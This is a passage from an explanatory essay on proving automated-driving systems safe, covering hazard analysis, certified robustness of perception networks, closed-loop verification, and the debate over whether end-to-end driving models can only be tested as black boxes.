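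Breaking a hazard down is easier than showing that the resulting list is complete. The seminar asks for requirements that are necessary and sufficient, but does not claim that anyone can yet produce them. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from Leveson's group at MIT, says that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that a thorough analysis can prevent whole classes of them. A rule against moving while someone may be under the car would work this way, since it applies however the person got there.

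Harel (2026) objects that STPA still assumes engineers can largely identify the hazardous scenarios, and the constraints that would prevent them, during design. That is a demanding assumption for a car on public roads. STPA also produces no probability, so, like any other list of requirements, it leaves the rest of the residual term unmeasured.

### Circular dependence between modules

Ullrich and colleagues object that modules which depend on each other's outputs can produce a bad manoeuvre from permissible values. This objection would apply even to a complete list of requirements if each requirement concerned only one module. They divide a car's awareness of its situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In a simple modular stack, information flows through these stages in order. More capable systems also send it backwards,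 so that understanding of the scene directs perception, and the planned path affects the forecast of what others will do.

One example is a street with a clear lane, a school on one side and a school bus on the other at the end of the school day. A perception module can correctly report that the lane is free even when it is unsafe to drive along it at the speed limit. To slow down, the car has to infer that children may step out from between parked vehicles, and that inference should lead it to examine the gaps between them. If the software has classified the street as ordinary, it may not examine the gaps closely, and it then receives no evidence that the classification is wrong.

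The same can happen when a car needs to merge into a busy lane. If the car plans to merge, the predictor forecasts that the driver behind will brake to make room, so the planner rates the merge as safe. If the car plans to wait, the predictor forecasts that the other driver will carry on, so the planner rates waiting as the right choice. The plan and forecast are consistent in both cases, but that is not evidence that the other driver has seen the car.

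The planner's contract guarantees a safe merge if the forecast is right, and the predictor's contract guarantees a correct forecast if the car follows its plan, so each guarantee depends on the other. Engineers can sometimes break this circle by making each module rely only on what the others delivered earlier, starting from a state known to be safe. They can also require the forecast to cover what the other driver might do if unaware of the car, but they can't check that requirement by comparing forecasts with recordings in which the automated car never tried to merge.

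Ullrich and colleagues make this argument in a review and present no experiment or crash to show how often such circular dependencies cause harm. It supports the limited conclusion that modules which depend on each other's outputs need a joint requirement and a joint test. A developer can treat prediction and planning as one part and test them together in closed loop. But if the plan also controls where perception is directed, that part must include perception too, which makes it almost the whole driving system.

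## Robustness certificates for perception networks

A robustness certificate is a proof that a perception network's output stays within stated bounds for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Unlike test results, the proof covers images that nobody has tested. How much it helps a safety argument depends on which images lie within that distance and how much the car benefits from a stable output.

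### What a certificate proves

Let f be the network, x₀ an image, S a set of altered versions of x₀, and P a property of the output. A local robustness certificate is a proof that f(x) has property P for every x in S. For a pedestrian detector, P might be that the network still reports a pedestrian.

Most certificates use one of two perturbation sets. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than ε. The ℓ₂ ball of radius r contains every image for which the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values is at most r.

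Both sets are far too large to test exhaustively. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are about 10^14,313 possible images.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a toy detector sees two brightness values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each may change by up to 0.1. It has two hidden neurons, each of which passes on a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero:

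h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Its score is h₁ − h₂, and it reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.78. On the original input the score is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which puts h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The score is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This bound is below 0.78, so the method neither proves that the score stays above 0.78 nor finds a failure. A score of 0.6 is impossible because x₁ would have to be 0.5 in one neuron and 0.7 in the other.

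Linear bounds avoid much of this error by keeping track of the inputs. The first neuron always equals x₁ + x₂. The second bends at zero, but a straight line through the two ends of its range never falls below it:

h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075.

Substituting both into the score gives a lower limit of 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075. This limit is smallest when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.75, which is still slightly too low.

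Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron switches on. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score equals x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Both lower bounds exceed 0.78, so the certificate is complete.

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps on graphics processors. Its α part uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes of the bounding lines, and its β part builds each split into the bound calculation. The verifier also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values. Each neuron that might need splitting can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. A verifier that runs out of time returns neither a proof nor a counterexample.

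### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

Formal verification is exact but computationally intensive (*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, 2025). Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks by certifying a vote among the network's outputs instead of the network itself. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class.

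Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives that class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. If something changes the original image by a length r, then in the worst case p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vote cannot change until the two are equal, which gives the radius in *Position* (2025):

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

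With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all the values, a change of length 0.32 moves each one by about 0.2 of one 8-bit brightness level, which is less than the camera can record. A change of the same length could instead move about 6,700 values by one level each, or a single value by 82 levels.

The computer can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples, so a real certificate uses a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, and holds with a stated confidence. The finite number of samples also caps the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all received the same class, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95. Computing that certificate would take about 17 minutes at 10 milliseconds per copy.

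The added noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, much larger than the changes the certificate covers. The network has to recognise a pedestrian through that noise, and the car has to use the vote over noisy copies of the image, because the certificate does not apply to the same network running once on a clean image.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 regular sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

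The table gives its results on five sets of vision problems.

| Task | Network or input size | Permitted change | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | One pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | 52 × 52 pixel images | Small change to the image | 66 of 72 | 0 |
| Everyday objects (vision transformers) | About 70,000 parameters | 1 brightness level per value | 123 of 200 | 0 |
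| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Five sizes of change | 0 of 45 | 36 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny shift or turn of the camera | 93 of 100 | 6 |

These counts are not certified rates, because the people who proposed the problems selected them. For the vision transformers, they removed images that were easy to certify and images with known counterexamples.

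Measuring a certified rate requires a whole test set. Ladner and colleagues report rates for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify, using 10,000 test images per network and allowing 1,000 seconds per image. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and the verifier certified 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for another network were 57.2% and 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, the figures for changes of up to one level were 41.2% and 27.8%.

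Verifiers can also make mistakes. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, although no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may use a better method, but it received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other problems, and a false proof is hard to detect without a known counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers.

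Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic while the network itself runs with limited precision. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that can be checked separately. A safety argument would also need such a proof, and it would have to cover the network exactly as it runs in the car, including rounding.

### Detection, segmentation and lidar

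Most certificates concern a single label for a whole image, but driving also requires locating objects. *Detection as Regression* (2020) extends smoothing to the coordinates of a detector's boxes. It takes the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies, because a few extreme boxes could skew an average. With σ = 0.25 and an image change of length 0.32, each median coordinate stays between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the original noisy results. If the noise scatters the boxes widely, the guarantee still holds, but that range is too wide to be useful.

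*LipSSD* (2026) describes such methods as difficult to deploy where detection has to be fast, and finds that formal verification cannot yet handle large detection models. The YOLO problems in the competition, for example, use 52-pixel images, in which a pedestrian 40 metres away would be about one pixel tall with a 90-degree field of view. The property to be proved is also modest, requiring only that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence.

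Segmentation networks label every pixel as road, person, vehicle and so on. Smoothing can certify these labels too, but it abstains on pixels where the leading class does not lead by enough (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). The planner must then handle pixels with no label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes.

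The paper's own method is much faster because it limits the network's sensitivity during construction. If the network is L-Lipschitz, changing the input by a length r changes the output by at most Lr. A pixel whose leading class is ahead by a margin m therefore keeps its label under any change shorter than m/(√2 L), which is the pixel's radius. To bound how many pixels in an image can change label, the method assumes that an attacker flips those with the smallest radii first. If every pixel has a radius of 0.05, a change of length 1 can flip at most 1²/0.05² = 400 pixels.

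Massena and colleagues produce these certificates in under 0.1 seconds for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is fast enough to use while driving and about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable guarantees. If a certificate allows up to 400 wrong pixels, those errors may be harmless when scattered over the sky, but they could also cover an entire distant pedestrian. A safety argument therefore needs a limit on errors among the pixels that matter, which the method can calculate if someone marks those pixels.

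Some researchers sample altered images and use conformal inference, a statistical technique, to predict the range of the network's outputs. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, so it can hold even if rare alterations cause a failure. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares this method with smoothing on Cityscapes.

Certificates for lidar are further from real driving conditions. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) divides each object's points into 32 smaller clouds and certifies more robustness than randomized smoothing at every size of change it tests. But it tests on computer models of objects from 40 categories, each sampled at 1,024 points. On the road, a lidar records only the near side of an object, often with few points, and the perception system must first separate the object from its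 surroundings. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides no guarantees, but it attacked detectors trained on driving data and found them fragile, even for objects near the car.

### From certified images to the road

Each certificate covers only one image and small changes to it, so a developer still has to show that the certified images represent what the system will encounter on the road. If 10,000 independent road images all received certificates, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that no more than 3 in 10,000 road images would fail to receive one. Ordinary accuracy testing has the same statistical limit, so certificates add information about each image but do not reduce the number of images needed.

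As a car moves, the certified neighbourhoods around successive camera frames do not overlap. At 15 m/s, a car that records ten frames a second moves 1.5 metres between them. Where the edge of a dark coat shifts across a bright wall, some pixel values can change by 100 levels or more, so a certificate that allows changes of two levels does not cover the next frame.

A car could instead calculate a certificate for every image its cameras capture, using a method as fast as Massena and colleagues'. The certificate would show that the network's output was stable, but not that it was correct. In Massena and colleagues' experiments, a pixel that the network misclassifies has a robustness radius of zero because the output is checked against a label supplied by a person, and a car on the road has no such label. When Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, a certificate of stability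 would have guaranteed the same mistake on all similar images.

No useful network can be stable everywhere, because its output has to change somewhere between an image of a pedestrian and one of an empty road. A car that braked whenever certification failed would brake for many images near those boundaries, and for images that the method was too weak to certify.

### Fog, glare and occlusion

Most of these certificates cover changes of only a few brightness levels, while weather causes much larger ones. In a standard model of fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, and the colour of the fog replaces what is lost. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 40 metres away keeps about 30% of its contrast. At that distance, a dark coat at level 30 seen through fog at level 200 appears at about level 149, a change of 119 levels.

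Enlarging the ball until it contains such images doesn't work. An ℓ∞ ball with a radius of 128 levels around any image includes a blank grey image. No detector could find a pedestrian in it, so no correct certificate of that size can exist.

Occlusion is just as far outside the certified sets. If a parked van covers a patch of 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 100 levels, the total change has a length of about 34, more than 100 times the smoothing radius of 0.32. Even physical movement can be difficult to include, and the camera shifts in the competition's indoor problems were only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

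A more promising approach is to describe the disturbance with a few numbers, so that the set contains foggy images but not arbitrary ones. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for four small networks that steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons of the kind in the hand-worked example. At each position along a road, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended the two:

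x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier now has one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 intervals and used linear bounds to limit the steering change in each. They had first tried a mathematical fog model. It reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but the networks reacted much more strongly to the model's fog than to the simulator's.

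However, the blend does not model lighter fog. If visibility in the full-strength fog is 100 metres, a halfway blend keeps about 52% of the contrast of an object 100 metres away, whereas real fog of half the density would keep 22%. A proof that covers all the blends can therefore miss a fog that the car will meet.

A learned image generator can describe a wider range of scenes. One set of competition problems uses a generator with five numerical inputs to draw a vehicle at a chosen distance, then passes the image to a network that estimates the distance. α,β-CROWN proved the required property in eight of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover every image the generator can draw from the permitted inputs, so their relevance depends on how closely the generator matches the camera.

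### From one frame to a whole drive

A single unstable frame may not matter. In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' braking example, the car had eight chances to detect an obstacle. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each steering network by its worst frame and found that this test rejected networks that drove well.

They switched to the average steering change over the whole route. A car in the middle of its lane had 0.67 metres to spare on each side, and they assumed that an error would last 1.85 seconds. At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), a steady steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that space in that time, so they took this as the limit for the average.

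Apart from clear conditions, where the change is zero by definition, the paper compared 12 combinations of network, road and condition with drives in the simulator, and the verdicts agreed in ten. The 1.85-second figure was chosen using drives on one of the two roads, so the six agreements on that road are weaker evidence than the four on the other.

In the two disagreements, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not issue a certificate. The verification covered cases where the strength of the fog or darkness varied from one position to the next, whereas each drive used a single strength. Withholding the certificates was correct for this larger set of conditions.

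Two of the agreements are less reassuring. On the second road, a car steered by a network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At full strength, fog changed the steering by an average of only 69% of the limit, and low sun by 37%. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, where the average exceeded the limit. But the laps used full strength, so intermediate strengths cannot explain why the car left its lane.

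Averaging over the route may be the reason. The verifier examined 133 positions on that road, about 1.6 seconds apart. A 1.6-second steering error of ten times the limit would move the car about 5 metres sideways but add only 7.5% of the limit to the average. Even a correct bound on the average therefore cannot guarantee that the car stays in its lane. The developer needs a model of how the car moves after each error and what its camera records next.

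### TaxiNet and the aircraft on the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues combined a vision network with such a model for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers the aircraft straight ahead, left or right, which affects the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

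There is no known formula for every image the camera could take from a given position. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divide position and heading into a limited number of states and treat the network as a classifier that picks one. They model the complete system as a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. A computer can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to break either limit.

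This analysis covers whole-system behavior that pixel certificates do not, but its result depends on the error probabilities in each state. A developer has to estimate these from images that represent the taxiway's light and weather. Averaging over bright and dark conditions could hide a dangerous error rate in the evening.

The Markov assumption also matters, because errors in successive pictures can share a cause, as in the braking example. If the states contain only position and heading, the model leaves out glare that lasts from one picture to the next and can greatly underestimate the chance of several errors in a row. An analyst could add glare to the state, but only if they had thought of it.

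Dividing positions into states hides differences within each state as well. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave systems with continuous positions and outputs for future work.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works in the opposite direction, deriving the assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. This assumption amounts to an assume-guarantee contract for the network. It might allow, for example, one estimate on the wrong side of the line but not three in succession. The developer then has a requirement based on the aircraft's safety rather than on a distance between images chosen for convenience, but still has to show separately that the network meets it on real images.

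Other researchers have replaced the taxiway camera with an image generator, so that a verifier can work directly with ranges of position and heading. Ladner and colleagues include 60 such problems, in which the verifier must determine whether the steering output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 59 and found a counterexample to the other. In these proofs, two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent all changes in the surroundings, including light, weather and the surface of the taxiway.

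## The claim that end-to-end models can only be tested as black boxes

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The tester presents a scene and records what the car does, without looking at anything in between. Critics often describe end-to-end models as black boxes, and the strongest version of the complaint leads to the conclusion that only road mileage can justify trusting them:

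1. An end-to-end model has no parts with requirements of their own, so nobody can test it piece by piece.
2. The numbers inside the network have no agreed meaning, so examining them does not show whether it is working properly.
3. Formal proof cannot handle networks of this size.
4. Behaviour is therefore the only evidence left.
5. Evidence about behaviour means miles on public roads.

Even if testers can judge an end-to-end model only by its behaviour, it does not follow that they need road miles, because they can also observe that behaviour in a simulator or on a test track. Anyone who insists on road miles must also show that simulators and tracks leave out too much. If simulators and tracks do leave out too much, modular cars need road miles as well. Waymo, for example, refuses to rely on a black box but still holds that nothing can replace driverless miles.

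### Who makes which claim

Of the critics discussed here, Agarwal comes closest to making the whole argument. He writes that end-to-end systems are difficult to validate because they lack clear component boundaries. He adds that assuring their safety is challenging "under current validation frameworks", which leaves open the possibility that better frameworks would make it easier. GM is developing the alternative he recommends.

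Waymo's August 2026 post of ten lessons warns that a network which turns pixels directly into steering commands risks "black box failures", because people cannot easily understand how it decides. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had found that such systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He may have meant that they drove less safely, which would imply that Waymo had some way of measuring them, or that Waymo could not show they were safe enough. Neither the post nor the interview gives results. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with its head start in testing and data.

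In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, tells Yoshida that end-to-end learning is "seductive" for companies but "dangerous for safety." He wants a layer in the middle of the network where people can see what is going on.

Many current systems already have some structure of this kind. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026), a research survey, finds that many influential end-to-end methods keep object queries, occupancy maps or safety filters. It calls a system end-to-end if its training is organised around the final driving decision, whatever its internal structure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the difference between the two companies. The black-box argument is strongest against a network with no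 readable outputs, and few leading developers describe their systems that way.

### Mobileye's argument about training data

In 2016, two researchers at Mobileye argued that the number of examples needed to test a system as one unit is proportional to 1/ε. Their later essay, *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024), is mainly about training and distinguishes two kinds of error. Approximation error arises when a design is too restricted to represent everything that matters on the road. Generalisation error arises when a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Dividing a system into parts increases approximation error, because a list of objects leaves things out, but reduces generalisation error, so the system needs much less training data.

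They give an example of how slowly data alone might reduce generalisation error. A car fails once in a million hours, and its developer wants to reduce that to once in 10 million hours. The failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour. A million cars each drive for an hour a day, so the fleet encounters about one of these situations a day, and engineers fix each one without creating new problems.

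Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that fixing the necessary 900 situations would take about three years. On their assumptions, it would take more than six years, because the fleet encounters the remaining situations less and less often. When 200 are left, the fleet encounters one of them every five days on average. They acknowledge that nobody knows how such situations are distributed.

This argument is about how long it takes to make a car reliable, not whether anyone could measure that reliability. The fleet in the example drives 30 million hours in a month. By the 3/n rule, a month without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at one per 10 million hours, provided the drivers' interventions recorded every failure.

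Mobileye's 2024 essay *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving?* makes the complaint about opacity more directly, listing transparency and controllability among the critical requirements for self-driving systems. It also compares Tesla's approach with Mobileye's. Mobileye sells a system made of separate parts, so it has a commercial interest in both arguments.

### Testing without component requirements

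Suppose a dummy pedestrian steps out in 1,000 track tests and the car brakes too late in ten. With a modular stack, engineers might find that the detector was late seven times and the planner three times. With a pure end-to-end network, they know only that it failed ten times. Engineers can measure the 1% failure rate in either case, but the lack of separate components makes the end-to-end network's failures harder to explain and repair. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong becomes "just short of impossible".

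The lack of separate parts matters more when the software changes. If engineers replace only the planner in a modular stack, they can keep their measurements of how often the detector misses a pedestrian at 40 metres, although they must recalculate how often a miss leads to a crash. Retraining an end-to-end network can alter every step from camera input to planned path, so none of the earlier results is certain to hold. Koopman says that a Waymo taxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and he distrusts any claim that the old safety data would apply to it.

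A learned module's requirements are also less complete than they look. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* (about 2016), Koopman says of machine learning in general that "you don't know how to write the requirements". If the people in the training images all wear orange safety shirts, the network may learn to recognise orange shirts instead of people. He calls this an inherent risk of inductive learning, or drawing general rules from examples.

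That risk applies equally to a separate pedestrian detector, which also lacks a complete specification. The detector is still easier to test than a complete driving network, because people agree more easily on what is in a scene than on how to drive through it.

Engineers can also list the parts inside a single network. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) divides a reference model into blocks such as an encoder, a denoiser and a path planner, whereas a conventional fault tree would treat an end-to-end model as one item. The paper then applies failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering method that lists the ways each part can fail and scores them. One listed failure is a phantom pedestrian caused by storing the denoiser's values with too little precision. Its scores are 9 for severity, 7 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, which multiply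 to 252, one of the two highest results in the analysis.

Pitale and colleagues work at Nvidia, which sells computers for automated cars. Their scores are expert judgements, so the 7 for frequency is not a measured failure rate. The method also requires access to the model's architecture, which an outside tester may not have. But it shows that analysts can look for hazards inside a model even without agreed modules. Testing a block such as the denoiser separately remains difficult, because nobody can label the correct values for its output.

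### Elluswamy's case against fixed interfaces

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer vision conference, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy (2025) argued that modular designs have their own problem because the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception system is. He conceded that Tesla once used a modular approach because it was much easier to debug.

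He has shown videos of a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road and of one reversing and driving around geese that were standing still. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he says that the birds' leg movements reveal whether they intend to cross, and asks whether a modular system would need a chicken leg detector. An interface that passed on only each bird's position and speed would omit the leg movements.

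He also argues that human values are hard to write in code. In one example, a car has to decide whether to drive through a large puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on the size of the puddle, whether anything is coming, and how far the car can see. A fixed rule against entering the oncoming lane would be wrong when the road is clear.

The puddle example is a good argument for learning to plan from data, but a modular stack can also include a learned planner. The bird example is a better argument against fixed interfaces, because a detector could meet its requirement by reporting every bird's position correctly and still omit information the planner needs. The resulting mistake would fall under the residual term. Guan and colleagues write that perception modules may be optimised for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Even Waymo now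 says it prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

Elluswamy's argument weakens the case for relying on component tests, but it doesn't make an end-to-end model easier to test. Tesla sells an end-to-end system, so it benefits if readers treat a weakness in modular designs as evidence for its own design.

### Whether the internal numbers have a meaning

Koopman told Yoshida that machine learning is uninterpretable: "You have no idea what you're looking at." That fairly describes the raw numbers inside most networks. But a modular stack also has readable values at the boundaries between its parts, and a developer can train an end-to-end model to produce some too.

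Elluswamy says that Tesla's network can predict objects, traffic lights and the space things occupy, and can produce plain-language explanations of its decisions. He says this "sort of gives some guarantees" about safety. But he says that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. A correct prediction of a pedestrian's position is reassuring only to the extent that the steering and braking depend on it.

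Naming the blocks of a network does not establish what their outputs mean. Yoshida describes a Bosch design with separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, which engineers can train together. Bosch's technology chief, Mathias Pillin, said that the interfaces adapt during this training. A signal that starts as a distance in metres, for example, may come to represent something else unless the training also rewards keeping its original meaning. Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no clear answer when someone in the audience asked how interpretable the interface was.

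Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries, accepts the critics' standard and claims to meet it. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Autonomous Vehicle International in an early interview that black-box AI was unsuitable for commercial deployment because people could not explain or verify it. The company now advertises its end-to-end trained system as ["fully interpretable"]. To assess that claim, an outsider would need to know which internal values engineers can read, how often those values are wrong, and whether changing them changes how the lorry drives.

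### How far formal proof can reach

The claim about proof is largely correct for networks of commercial size. The largest network in the 2026 verification results described earlier had 138 million parameters, and the proofs covered only limited changes to single images. GAIA-2, one of the models on which Pitale and colleagues base their reference design, has 8.4 billion parameters, about 60 times as many.

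The obstacle to formal proof is a network's size, not its end-to-end design. The steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues analysed were end-to-end in the narrowest sense, but they were small enough for a verifier to handle. Such proofs are as far out of reach for large detectors in modular stacks as for large driving networks. Matthieu Roy, a software dependability engineer in France, was discussing image recognition, not end-to-end driving, when he told IEEE Spectrum that nobody would put this kind of machine-learning algorithm into an aircraft because nobody could prove it correct.

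A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. An engineer can write down a limit on the change in steering, but not a formula that identifies, among all possible camera images, those that require braking. If a modular interface gives the planner a short list of positions and speeds, an engineer may be able to prove that the planner keeps a safe distance whenever the list is correct. The modular interface is less of an advantage if the planner is itself a large network or also receives embeddings.

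Surveys in 2026 do not suggest that this problem is close to being solved. Guan and colleagues, who searched for work published up to June 2026, list runtime safety assurance among the open challenges for end-to-end driving, along with planning that accounts for uncertainty and validating world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Checking a network's safety while it drives is therefore still a research problem, separate from proving anything about the network in advance.

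### Evidence from data and development

Besides testing how an end-to-end network behaves, a developer can examine how it came to behave that way. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety argument for Wayve's end-to-end system that draws on this kind of evidence. One author works at Wayve and the others at the University of Warwick. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety arguments that records possible objections, called defeaters, alongside the claims and evidence.

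They divide development into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars on the road. At each stage the developer makes claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and a further claim about how well someone has checked each of these. That makes at least 150 smaller arguments. The case study sets out three groups of them:

- For the requirements, the evidence includes reviewed documents, records of changes, and a report that scores the training and test data using a method called OASISS. Innovate UK Business Connect describes the method as applicable to both modular and end-to-end systems.
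- For testing, it consists of the CVs of test managers, developers and others, with reports on whether each person is suitably qualified.
- For cars already on the road, it covers methods for monitoring them, analysing incidents with techniques such as STPA, and retesting the software after a change.

This evidence could reveal problems that a driving test misses. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out that engineers had to remove rolling stops, in which drivers pass a stop sign without fully stopping, from the recordings used to train Tesla's network. A reviewer could search the recordings for any remaining rolling stops without testing the car on the road. But Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that mistakes in selecting data are harder to find than mistakes in code. Clean data also doesn't guarantee that the network learned the intended rule, as Koopman's orange-shirt example illustrates.

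The case study lists the types of evidence Wayve would need but does not report what the evidence shows. Chen and colleagues replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. Their argument therefore also depends on a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct, which documents and CVs cannot settle. If a car meets all its requirements, any failure would come from something they left out, so the side claim amounts to saying that the residual term is small.

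Evidence about development can still reduce the mileage a developer needs. In the earlier conservative Bayesian example, an assessor who begins with 50% confidence that the car meets its strict goal needs about 273 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Starting with 90% confidence reduces this to 69 million. Good records of data and testing might justify some of that increase in starting confidence, but Chen and colleagues give no way to calculate how much.

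### Tests of behaviour away from public roads

Wayve and Waabi do not accept that evidence about behaviour has to come mainly from road miles. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that a developer can't simply add data and hope that hallucinations go away. Thirumalai similarly warned that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Wayve's research programme with the University of Warwick covers scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This list of research areas does not show how well any of the methods perform.

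Waabi relies more heavily on simulation. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the company recreates real drives in its simulator and compares the paths its software takes in the real and simulated versions. Urtasun says that if the paths match across enough realistic situations, Waabi has "basically" proven that simulation and reality do not differ, and can then do less road testing.

That conclusion is too strong. If Waabi compared 1,000 randomly chosen drives and the paths matched every time, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 0.3% under the 3/n rule. Situations that lead to serious crashes are much rarer than that, so the simulator could be wrong about all of them. The comparison is good evidence about ordinary driving and any rare situations that Waabi deliberately includes.

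Tesla uses a neural network as its simulator. Engineers can replay an old failure with new software, or change a recording so that another car cuts in. In one replay that Elluswamy showed, the newer software gave a pedestrian more room. The simulator had left out a stop sign, which he said was not the important detail. He was probably right in that case, but engineers need a reliable way to decide which omissions matter.

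Elluswamy says that Tesla trains the simulator and the driving network differently so that engineers can verify them independently. He also says that both learn from shared data, so a situation missing from the recordings could be missing from both. He calls evaluation the hardest of the three main challenges in building such a system. These methods let a developer test a black box without driving it on public roads, but the developer still has to compare the simulator with reality.

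### What developers have disclosed

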